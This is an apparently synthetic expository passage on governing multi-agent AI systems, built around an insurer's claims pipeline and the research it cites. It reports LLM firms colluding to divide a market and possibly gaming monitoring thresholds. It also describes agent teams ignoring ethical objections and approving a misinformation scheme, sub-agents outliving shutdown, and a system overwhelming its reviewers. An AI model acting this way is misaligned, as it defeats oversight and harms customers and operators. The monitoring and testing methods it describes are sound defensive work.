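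If the graph's only states are "active" and "suspended", a small pricing anomaly could bring the same penalty as systematic market manipulation. More states allow milder penalties for smaller offences, but they make the graph harder to audit and calibrate. The framework does not prescribe a best graph, so whoever uses it has to find one that suits the agents and the task.

### The simulated market

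In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model instructed to maximise long-run profit, could make two products. The models could not message each other, but they saw the quantities, prices and profits of the last 30 rounds and kept notes for themselves.

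The researchers defined collusion by its results, so they did not need evidence of an agreement. They looked for two signs that the firms had divided the market:

- **Specialisation:** each firm makes mostly one product. The measure is the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their average.
- **Concentration:** one firm dominates the sales of a product. The measure is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms sell equal amounts and 1 when one firm sells everything.

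They compared both measures with the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither firm can raise its profit by changing only its own quantities. They then gave each run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run counted as severe if, for example, specialisation was more than 2.5 times its equilibrium level.

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules about competition. In the second, they read a written constitution that prohibited coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, they were subject to a governance graph. Each round, a notice listed both firms' current status, any penalties and how to return to good standing. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm could not produce.

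The researchers used three pairs of identical models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and the three possible mixed pairs. Each pair completed 15 runs under each condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

| | No rules | Written constitution | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
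| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit in dollars | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the average tier for all six pairs. The constitution had inconsistent effects, lowering the average for the Grok pair from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising it for the GPT-5 Mini pair from 2.93 to 3.60. Pairing models from different companies did not help. Without rules, those pairs averaged 3.22, while pairs of identical models averaged 2.98.

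The threat of a fine was not enough by itself. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs under the graph included at least one of these. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the logic of deterrence with a simple condition. If p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction and S is the expected cost of that sanction, collusion does not pay when:

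p × S ≥ the extra profit from colluding

If colluding earns a firm an extra 100 dollars a round and the chance of a sanction is 25%, the sanction has to cost at least 400 dollars.

### How far to trust the result

The researchers judged the graph partly on whether firms did what the notices advised. The Oracle monitored specialisation and concentration, the notices advised firms to diversify, and the researchers then used the same two measures to assess success. A firm could follow the notices and improve on both measures without competing any harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

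A divided market also does not always mean higher prices. The experiment was based on an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which each product's price was 100 dollars minus half its total quantity, and each firm could make one product for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50. Each firm would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other in equilibrium, but Lin's firms often settled on roughly 80 and 5. That is 3.2 times the equilibrium level of specialisation and would count as severe collusion, yet the total supply of each product would rise from 73 units to 85, and the price would fall from about 63 dollars to 57.50. The tiers therefore measure how far firms divided the market, not how much customers lost. The lower profits under the graph do not show whether customers were better off either, because fines also reduced profits.

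The comparison with the constitution was also uneven. The researchers tried several versions of the graph's penalties before fixing one for the main runs, while the constitution was a single unchanging text. Firms under the graph also received new feedback every round, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders. The constitution's failure does show that a prohibition can fail when an agent's main instruction is to make money. But a detailed written rule prevented every violation in the POLIS experiment, so written rules are not useless.

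### From rival firms to auditors

The market was close to the worst case on Drexler's list, with only two firms that met repeatedly and could see everything the other did. Their division of the market is therefore consistent with both his argument and Yudkowsky's. The result does suggest that two of Drexler's remedies, limiting communication and using different models, are weak on their own, since the firms had no direct channel and the mixed pairs used models from different companies. It doesn't show how well a defector can break up a plot, because neither firm could report the other.

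For the insurer, the experiment is most relevant to its dealings with outside companies. Suppose two repair firms use agents to bid for the insurer's work. One might end up with nearly all the bodywork and the other with nearly all the glass, while both raise their prices. The insurer can see the bids, compare them with prices elsewhere, and give less work to firms whose bids look coordinated. This sanction matters to both firms because they want the insurer's money.

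Collusion between the assessor and the auditor would be much harder to detect than collusion in the simulated market, where every quantity was public and software could calculate the signs of collusion directly. When an auditor deliberately passes a false claim, its file can look just like that of a valid claim. Suppose a person investigates a random 5% of paid claims and always recognises a false one. If a false claim brings the colluders 9,000 dollars, the penalty would have to be at least 180,000 dollars to make the fraud unprofitable.

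It is also unclear whether a penalty would deter an auditor. The simulated firms had a reason to avoid fines because they were instructed to maximise profit. An auditor without that instruction may have no reason to avoid a fine, and other sanctions are doubtful too because, as Törnberg points out, operators can copy or replace agents. The insurer should therefore rely more on removing the reasons and opportunities to collude.

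A first step is to stop scoring the auditor on how many claims it closes and instead score it on the false claims it catches and the valid ones it wrongly stops, as confirmed by later investigation. Giving the auditor a different model and a new context for each claim also helps, and the assessor should not be able to look up which claims the auditor has stopped before. Ordinary software should choose claims for investigation at random, without telling any agent which ones. The simulated market's Oracle was also ordinary software, which is a sensible precaution because a language model assigned to watch for collusion could join it.

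## Assigning responsibility when several agents or organisations are involved

Penalties have little effect on an agent that its operator can copy or replace, so when a claim is handled wrongly, the consequences have to fall on a person or a company. Dividing the work makes it harder to decide which one. Suppose the insurer pays for a car repair that never happened. Nobody answers for the loss, because each team can show that its part worked. The intake agent copied the invoice correctly, the assessor correctly found that the policy covered the damage, the auditor correctly found that the file matched the documents, and the payment agent sent exactly the approved amount.

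An investigator has to ask which agent's step caused the harm, on whose authority that agent acted, and who could have prevented the harm. These may be different parties. For example, a repairer's agent might have sent a false invoice on its owner's orders, while only a manager at the insurer could have stopped the payment.

### Missing records

Each agent has only its own context, so the history of a claim is scattered among several agents unless the insurer collects it. Reid and colleagues recommend logging every agent's actions, messages, intermediate results and relevant context. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires organisations that follow it to keep such logs.

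The log should also identify each running copy of an agent. If the insurer runs 50 copies of its assessor under one name, the log will show that "the assessor" approved a false claim, but not which copy did so or what it had read. Reid and colleagues also suggest recording how each agent interpreted the messages it received. Without that record, an investigator can see that the intake agent sent the right figure and the assessor used the wrong one, but not where the misunderstanding began.

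### Complete records that are hard to interpret

A complete log can still leave the cause unclear. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were answering questions with tools such as web browsers. In each failure, they looked for the decisive error, which they defined by imagining a corrected run. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if:

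Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

The steps before t stay the same, and the later steps change to follow from the correction. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts as the cause.

Three experts spent 84 hours finding these errors, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers and sometimes disagreed until they discussed the case.

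The researchers then gave the task to GPT-4o. When it read the whole log at once, it identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 8.7%. When it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it detected, it identified the right step in 14.2%. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

Later methods do better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, work backwards from the point where the failure became visible. Their software maps which steps used information from earlier ones and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops where agents repeat themselves without making progress. It then picks up to four possible causes, and a model judges whether correcting each one would have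 made the run succeed. The table gives their comparison of methods on the failures that Zhang and colleagues collected. No method had access to the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent, hand-built system | Right step, hand-built system | Right agent, generated systems | Right step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
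| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| One step at a time | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4o, so the improvement did not come from a newer model. Three more recent models found the right step less often with the same method. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports raising accuracy at finding the right step by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. Liao and colleagues did not compare their method with this one, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

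The insurer's fixed workflow is probably closer to the generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps, than to the hand-built one, whose logs run to 130. Even for the generated systems, the best method in the table picks the wrong step half the time. That is accurate enough to give a human investigator a list of suspects, but not to decide which company should bear a loss. The results may be more useful when combined across many failures. Zhang and colleagues found that even their simple methods correctly identified the agent most often responsible for failures in the hand-built system, so a developer would know where to start making repairs.

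This is difficult partly because experts' judgements are themselves uncertain. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, that avoids this problem. Its developers took successful runs, planted one error in each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they know the cause of every failure. But real failures often involve several mistakes, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a single failure can have several valid explanations.

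In a system built on separate checks, the rule of choosing the earliest decisive error can hide the failure of a later check. If the intake agent records a false loss and the auditor overlooks it, correcting either step would have prevented the payment. Under the rule, only the intake agent is responsible, although the auditor's whole job is to catch such errors. An insurer that repaired only the earliest error each time would never learn that its auditor was failing.

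### Harm without a decisive step

Sometimes correcting any single step would not have changed the outcome. Suppose a storm damages 500 houses, and the agent handling each claim marks its request for a surveyor as urgent. Each request is reasonable by itself, but together they fill the surveyors' diaries, and a family whose roof has collapsed waits three weeks. The family would still have waited if one agent had marked its request as routine, so no request passes the test for a decisive error.

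Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that only the whole set of agents can count as the cause. They recommend deciding in advance who will answer for such an outcome, for example by making one person the owner of the system or of a particular control. At the insurer, that could be the manager who decides how to allocate surveyors. This person did not directly cause the delay but can change the rule that led to it.

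### On whose authority an agent acted

Identifying the agent at fault does not establish who is answerable for it, because the link between an agent and its principal can break in several ways.

Shared credentials are the simplest obstacle to assigning responsibility. If the payment agent, two other agents and a member of staff all use the same login, the bank's records show that the insurer made a payment but not who ordered it. Each agent should have its own login and a named owner. An agent should not use an employee's login either, because the records will then attribute the agent's actions to the employee.

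When an agent serves several principals, the log has to record which principal requested each task, as well as which agent did it. The insurer's correspondence agent, for example, might write letters for both the claims department and the fraud team. If it tells a customer that they are under investigation, the agent's identity does not show which team asked for the letter.

Agents can also keep running after the agent that started them has been shut down. Suppose an orchestrator starts three sub-agents to collect missing invoices, and a technician then shuts it down because it is sending the wrong requests. Unless the shutdown also reaches the sub-agents, they may carry on emailing repairers with nobody in charge of them. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal to every agent it started. Since the signal may fail, each agent should also have a time limit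 after which it stops automatically. A cap on how many sub-agents can run at once limits the damage from any that keep running.

Within one company, these are mostly failures of ordinary administration, and Reid and colleagues say mature standards already provide the technology to fix them. But Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that finding the decisive step will stay difficult even with excellent records.

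### When agents work faster than people can review

The person who approved a payment is usually seen as the one who could have stopped it, which is fair only if that person had a real chance to notice the problem. Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes to check a payment properly and can spend six hours a day on checks, enough for 60 payments. If a storm raises the number of large claims and the agents send 600 payments in a day, the reviewer has 36 seconds for each.

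Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers then tend to start trusting the system's output and stop forming their own view. Repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the knowledge they need to spot a mistake. This can go on for months before a serious error gets through, while the records show a human approval on every payment.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers. An attacker could do something similar by submitting a false claim on the busiest day after a storm.

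The insurer can set a maximum number of reviews per person and make the agents wait when the queue exceeds it. Its 10,000-dollar limit already keeps small payments out of the queue. Reid and colleagues also recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the agents. Reviewers need the power to pause an agent or withdraw its access, because someone who can only approve or refuse single payments cannot stop an agent that keeps producing bad ones. They should also decide some cases themselves to maintain their skills.

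If the insurer does none of this, the manager who allowed 600 requests to reach one person bears more responsibility for a false claim than the reviewer who signed it.

### Three tiers of governance

So far, the insurer has controlled every agent. In a report prepared at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

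| Tier | Controls that remain | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|
| **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent | Complete logs, identities, permissions, shutdown, human review and testing of the whole system | The organisation alone |
| **Federated governance:** several organisations share agreed rules | The same controls over each organisation's own agents, plus shared identities and logs, common definitions, delays before payments become final, and a way to settle disputes | Each organisation for its own agents, and the participants together or the platform's operator for the rest |
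| **Open environments:** no common authority exists | Narrow permissions, spending limits, checks on every outside message, and the choice not to deal with a stranger | Each organisation for its own agents; shared standards bind only those who volunteer |

An organisation can be in a wider tier than it thinks. The insurer may have designed its intake agent to receive documents from people, but if a repairer starts using an agent to send invoices, the insurer's system will interact with an agent the insurer does not govern. This can happen without any decision by the insurer.

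Under federated governance, each company's log covers only what happens within that company. Reid and colleagues propose joining the logs through a shared identity system and having each participant sign the record of what its agents did. A company signs a record by adding a code made with a secret key, and anyone can then confirm that the code came from that company. The signature proves that the company committed itself to the record, but not that the record is true. If a repairer signs an invoice for a new door, it can't later deny having sent the invoice, even if it never supplied the door.

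Joined logs also cannot settle a dispute about what the agents' words meant. Reid and colleagues give the example of an order for 18 units of coffee, due on 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent understands 18 crates on 3 July. Both companies have the same record, and each agent followed its own company's conventions. The companies need to agree on definitions beforehand, or at least on who will settle disputes about them.

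Mistakes are also harder to reverse across a boundary. In another of their examples, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit during a negotiation, but the agent relies on the old limit and closes a deal above the new one. Since the seller may already have acted on the deal, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have allowed time to cancel.

In open environments, no organisation has the authority to issue identities to every agent. An agent that cheats can return under another name, or create several identities that recommend one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. Reid and colleagues compare the lack of an identity issuer for agents to an earlier gap on the web, which Let's Encrypt filled by issuing free certificates that let browsers verify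 a website's identity. Agents have no equivalent, and no organisation has both the standing and the funding to provide one.

An organisation in the open tier can still limit what its own agents do. Reid and colleagues advise it to treat every outside agent as a possible attacker, however cooperative that agent seems. The organisation can also adopt voluntary identity standards, although these help only when the other party has adopted them too.

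### Markets built for agents

Agents from different owners could also deal with one another in a virtual market with enforceable rules. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposed such markets, and the later *Distributional AGI Safety* develops them into a set of safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues are concerned about a larger danger than insurance fraud. They think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of narrower agents that trade skills, and that testing each agent separately could miss it.

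The central measure Tomašev and colleagues propose is insulation. The market is kept separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person checks outputs such as payments before they affect the real world. Complete insulation would be safest, but it would make the market nearly useless, since its value comes from affecting the world outside. Tomašev and colleagues therefore prefer a barrier with a few defined, monitored openings.

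Inside the market, each agent has a permanent cryptographic identity tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. The same applies to any agent it helps create, so an orphaned sub-agent would still have an owner on record. *AgentCity* likewise links each agent to a responsible person.

An audit ledger records transactions and decisions. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from earlier data, so if someone altered an old entry, the later hashes would no longer match. Like signatures, the hashes reveal later changes to a record but don't guarantee that it was accurate when it was written.

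An agent's reputation determines whether it may take part in the market. Before an agent accepts a high-stakes task, its owner deposits a bond. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the market pays the bond to the injured party or an insurance pool. As with fines, the bond must be larger when misconduct is less likely to be detected. If the overseer catches one false invoice in five, deterring an 8,000-dollar fraud takes a bond of at least 40,000 dollars, which many honest repairers could not afford.

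Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures are not fully developed in practice, and they do not report testing the complete design. The design assumes that failures in its several layers of defence are largely uncorrelated, an assumption that often proves false for panels of models. Reid and colleagues add that no reputation system in use both resists fake identities and corrects for language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism when combining reviews.

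Whoever runs the identity register and the ledger could also misuse them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this risk of capture but don't claim to have solved it. Careful agents may also lose business to cheaper ones that skip the safety checks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more, but they concede that buyers cannot always estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

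### Law and official guidance

These technical records do not determine who is legally liable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest company law as a model, because it can hold a firm liable as a single entity without first establishing which employee was at fault. A similar rule for groups of agents would remove the need to identify a decisive step, but lawmakers would have to create it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* the same year. Reid and colleagues list both as guidance on governing single agents, which organisations need before they can deal with the further problems of a chain of agents.

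Their own report identifies who can act on each risk, but makes no policy recommendations and leaves legal questions to lawyers and regulators. They observe that current legal doctrine traces harm to a principal who has obligations and can be held accountable for them. They also say that many regulatory regimes rest on general principles whose application to agents' conduct has yet to be worked out.

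The insurer therefore needs legal advice, in each country where it operates, on which duties it keeps when it relies on another company's agent. It can settle much of the rest by contract. Its agreement with repairers could make each one answerable for anything its agent sends, require it to keep the agent's logs for a fixed period, and specify how quickly it must return money paid in error.

### The repairer's false invoice

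Suppose the insurer pays some repairers directly. One repairer's agent sends an invoice for 8,000 dollars that charges for a door and a wing nobody replaced. The intake agent records the invoice accurately, the policy covers the damage, and the auditor finds that the file matches the documents. The amount is below 10,000 dollars, so no person has to sign. The payment agent sends the money to the account on record for that repairer. Two weeks later, the customer complains that the car still has its old door.

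The repairer's invoice was the decisive step. None of the insurer's agents broke a rule or misread a document, so searching the insurer's logs for a faulty agent would be a waste of time.

The payment agent acted on the insurer's authority, but it is less clear who authorised the invoice. The owner may have told the repairer's agent to add the parts, the agent may have made them up to complete a form, or an outsider may have hijacked it. Only the repairer's records can show which happened, and a dishonest owner has a motive to destroy them. Under the contract described above, the insurer can recover the money without knowing which explanation is true. The repairer chose the agent and is better placed than the insurer to supervise it, which justifies applying the rule even when an outsider hijacked the agent, though this may seem harsh.

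The claims manager who decided that repairs under 10,000 dollars need no inspection is the person who could have stopped the payment. Calling the repairer would expose an invoice forged by a customer, but in this case the repairer would have confirmed the invoice. The customer had the missing information, so the insurer could ask customers to confirm the work with photographs before it pays. The manager might still reasonably decide that checking every small repair costs more than the occasional fraud. In that case, the insurer accepted the loss as a cost, and the manager should answer for that decision.

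How much the insurer recovers depends on the tier. If the repairer belongs to a network with shared rules, the insurer has a signed invoice, a verified company and a way to settle the dispute. A payment delay of a few days might even have let the customer's complaint arrive in time. If the invoice came from an unknown agent on the open internet, the insurer may have only a business name and an email address, and both could disappear the next day. The insurer should establish who is answerable for that agent before paying, and if it can't, the guard should refuse to release the money.

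## Testing the system as a whole

None of the insurer's agents made a mistake in handling the repairer's false invoice, yet the insurer lost 8,000 dollars. Testing each agent separately would not have predicted the loss, because every agent would have passed. The insurer also has to test the agents, rules and guards together.

### When safe agents make an unsafe system

Agents that each behave well can still exhaust something they share. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Huang, Truong and colleagues call shared tools, computing power and public databases "artificial commons", after the common pastures that herders may overgraze because each gains by adding one more animal. They propose evaluating a model together with the rules it works under, which they call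 the "model-in-institution". The paper offers an argument and an agenda for tests, so the evidence has to come from experiments elsewhere.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, in which four copies of the same model acted as households with spare electricity by day and a shortage at night. Each had to keep its own supply going and could draw on a shared reserve, but they could not communicate. The reserve refilled more slowly once it fell below a certain level. All three models tested preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum renewal rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents drew the reserve below its best level within five to seven rounds and later had less electricity.

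The agents could have avoided this by demanding less. The researchers calculated that even households concerned only with their own supply would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. No single request did much harm, so a tester who examined one response at a time would have found nothing wrong. However, the agents had no rule about sharing and no way to agree on one, so the result shows only what can happen without an institution.

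Other group tests are practical to run before a system goes into use. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models write strategies for three games about shared resources and turn them into code. Developers can read such a strategy in advance and run it in groups of up to 256 agents. Group performance varied widely between models. When simulated users copied the strategies that earned more, selfish strategies took over in the larger groups.

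Combining agents can also weaken the checks between them. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave the same 12 business tasks to one agent and to a team using the same model. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met business goals better but followed the model's published ethical guidelines less closely. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin gave the single agent's work an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1, and the teams' work 0.38.

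The transcripts suggest why. Agents that raised ethical concerns got no reply, and their colleagues then stopped emailing them. In one software task, an agent proposed a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible because misinformation attracted more views. The reviewing agent had written a more balanced program itself but approved the proposal anyway. An insurer that tested its auditor only in isolation could miss this kind of deference.

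Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two GPT models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 62,808 trials in which six models answered safety questions directly and through three kinds of surrounding software. Two kinds barely changed the average safety score. The third, which split each question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 percentage points, but much of the drop occurred because splitting removed the multiple-choice options. The effects on individual models also varied widely. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, splitting the questions lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8. A developer therefore cannot assume that a combination is either safer or less safe than its parts.

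### Changing one rule at a time

A tester can find out what a rule does by changing only that rule, keeping the models and tasks the same, and comparing the outcomes. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) applied this method to the rule that determines who bears the loss when a group fails.

In Chen's game, three agents share 12 units of resources and have up to three rounds to contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short in a round, one of them may be eliminated, depending on the rule. Elimination represents a penalty such as shutting an agent down. If they are still short after the last round, all the remaining agents are eliminated. Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 targets to make 228 situations, and ran each under five rules with seven models, for 33,924 games. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated for three of the models.

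| Who is eliminated after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the last round | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| One agent at random | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| One agent chosen by vote | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The agent with the least | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The agent with the most | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Across the seven models, changing only the rule moved this share by 22 to 58 percentage points. No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the agent with the most was best for Gemini 3 Pro and worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. Eliminating the agent with the least was never clearly the safest for any model in any situation.

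That rule gives the richer agents a reason to let the group fail. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents could reach it together, but if they contribute nothing in the first round, only the poorest agent is eliminated.

Chen then removed the sentence that named the poorest agent as the one to bear the loss, without changing the payoffs. With GPT-5.1, a poorest agent was then eliminated in 22% of one-round games, down from 81%. In three-round games, the share fell only from 87% to 65%, because the agents could work out the hidden rule from the first elimination. Replacing dramatic wording with neutral wording made little difference.

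The game is much simpler than an insurer's work. The agents could not communicate, elimination was the only kind of loss, and the models are no longer the latest. The method is more useful to the insurer than the percentages. If the insurer suspends whichever assessor has closed the fewest claims when the queue gets too long, the other assessors might pass their hardest claims to the one who is already behind. The insurer could run the same claims under this rule and under one that suspends nobody, and compare how many claims the assessors pass on.

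*CoopEval* compared rules meant to help agents cooperate. Contracts and neutral mediators worked best among capable models, while cooperation based on repeated dealings fell sharply when an agent's partners kept changing.

Törnberg proposes a wider programme of experiments in which matched populations of agents work under different rules. Some would use factorial designs, which test every combination of several rules, because one rule can strengthen or cancel the effect of another. Suppose the insurer pays 20 of 100 planted false claims under its present rules. It pays 15 if the auditor records its view before seeing the assessor's, and 14 if the auditor uses a different model from the assessor. If it still pays 14 with both changes, recording the view first adds nothing when the models differ. If it pays 5, the two changes reinforce each other.

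Törnberg would use separate measures for what the agents achieve and whether they stay within their authority, since a rule that improves one may damage the other. The experiments would also look for informal habits that the rules don't cover. As Törnberg points out, the experiments can show whether agents pursue the goals people set, but not whether those goals are legitimate.

### Planting known errors at each handoff

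The insurer can apply the same method to its own safeguards in five tests. It should begin with planted errors, because the later tests can reuse the same files.

To test each handoff, the insurer takes old claims whose correct outcome it knows and runs each one twice, once unchanged and once with software altering what one agent passes to the next. The software might change 4,000 dollars to 40,000 or delete the requirement for an inspection. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, used matched pairs of this kind to isolate an error's effect.

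A check is ineffective if it rejects faulty files no more often than clean ones, however many it rejects. It is also ineffective if it detects an error but the payment goes ahead unchanged. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed multi-agent runs and found that the system detected a fault in about a third of them but never removed the resulting error.

The insurer should trace each planted error through the files, not just check the final payment. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) warns that a result can look right even after an agent has silently dropped a constraint. That claim may not have depended on the constraint, but a later claim might.

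Missing information deserves particular attention. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents in an experiment of more than 29,000 runs. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When part of a message was missing, the figure was 76.2%.

Zhou and colleagues also found that changing how the agents were connected turned 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs into successes, while changing the model did so for only 0.2% to 4.5%. The best arrangement helped mainly when an agent could get the missing evidence by another route. If planted errors get past the auditor, the insurer should therefore check whether the auditor can reach the original documents before paying for a better model.

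Automatic scoring can count an agent's correction of an error as a new error. An auditor that writes "the file says 40,000 dollars, but the invoice says 4,000" repeats the false figure to correct it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an AI judge that made this mistake when scoring a team of travel-planning agents. A person should read a sample of the scored files.

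### Replacing one agent with a faulty one

A planted error tests how the system handles one bad file, but a faulty agent can produce many bad files and defend them. To test for this, the insurer could replace the assessor with an agent that approves every claim and writes a convincing reason for each. In other runs, it could replace the intake agent with one that invents losses, or the payment agent with one that tries to change the account number.

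If the insurer pays every false claim that the faulty assessor approves, the later safeguards are ineffective. The insurer should also compare the damage a faulty agent causes with what it expected that agent to be able to do alone. For example, if a faulty payment agent can send money to a new account, it has a power it was not supposed to have.

In earlier experiments, results depended heavily on how the agents were arranged. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite a study that made some agents clumsy or malicious. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, but by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Adding agents that challenged or inspected the others' work corrected up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

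How well a system withstands faulty agents also depends on the task. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of seven agents still did well on school mathematics when six members were malicious, but they did well on a set of safety questions only when connected in certain ways. A sound agent can often check a calculation for itself, but it may be unable to check whether a car door was replaced. The insurer should therefore test faulty agents on claims rather than general puzzles.

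### Removing one check at a time

If removing a check leaves the number of wrong payments unchanged, the check may be useless, or another check may be catching the same errors. Suppose 2% of false claims get through when the insurer uses both an auditor and a search for duplicate invoices, and the rate stays at 2% when it removes either one. If removing both raises the rate to 10%, either check alone can stop the extra 8%. The insurer should therefore test the system with pairs of checks removed before it permanently drops any one check.

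The insurer should run these tests with the planted errors and faulty agents so that every check has something to stop. Otherwise, a check that works could look useless.

The presence of a reviewer can also change how other agents behave. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may make them less careful, because each assumes that someone else is responsible for finding problems. To test this, the insurer could compare three versions of the system:

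- the real auditor reviews each file;
- a dummy auditor approves everything, but the other agents do not know this;
- there is no auditor, and the other agents know it.

If the system does as well with a dummy auditor as with the real one, the real auditor's judgement adds nothing. If the system makes fewer wrong payments with no auditor than with the real one, the auditor is probably making the other agents careless.

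### Comparing with a single agent

A team of agents usually uses more computation than a single agent, and that alone may explain why it does better. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same budget of reasoning text, and the single agents matched or beat the teams on questions that required several linked steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise calls for comparisons with strong single agents on equal budgets before anyone attributes gains to collaboration.

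The insurer should compare the team with a single agent that has the team's whole budget and can use some of it to check its own work. Both versions should have the same payment guard, since otherwise the guard's effect would be mistaken for the team's. If the single agent lets through no more false claims than the team, dividing the work does not help catch mistakes.

The division might still limit damage, so the insurer should repeat the comparison after hiding instructions in the documents. If an attacker can steal at least as much by deceiving one member of the team as by deceiving the single agent, the division does not limit the damage, though it may still make the system faster.

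### Repeating the tests after every update

A new model can change which safeguards matter. When Shen and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared on the consultancy tasks and on a hospital treatment task. On the news recommendation task, both the team and the single agent improved, but the gap stayed the same.

Chen recommends testing again after any change to the model, the instructions, the rules or the available resources. The insurer should measure how much each check contributes before and after the update. If removing the auditor used to raise the number of wrong payments and no longer does, the new assessor may have become good enough not to need the auditor, or the two may now miss the same false claims. The insurer can tell which by counting the false claims that get past both.

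### How many clean trials are enough

A safeguard that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If the true rate of violations is q and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in n trials is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The provenance guard in POLIS allowed no violations in 384 trials. The upper limit on its violation rate, q, is therefore 0.78%, so the true rate could still be about eight violations per 1,000 trials. If only 96 of those trials tested a particular loophole, the limit for that loophole alone would be 3.1%.

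The insurer needs 2,995 trials without a violation to show that the violation rate is below 0.1%. If one violation occurs, it needs about 4,740 trials in total to show the same thing. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an insurer that handles 100,000 similar claims a year would have 100 violations.

Rerunning the same claim adds less information than testing a new one. The formula for the effective number of votes gives a rough correction. Suppose the insurer runs 100 claims 30 times each, for 3,000 trials, and results for the same claim have a correlation of 0.5. These trials are worth only 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 194 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1.5%.

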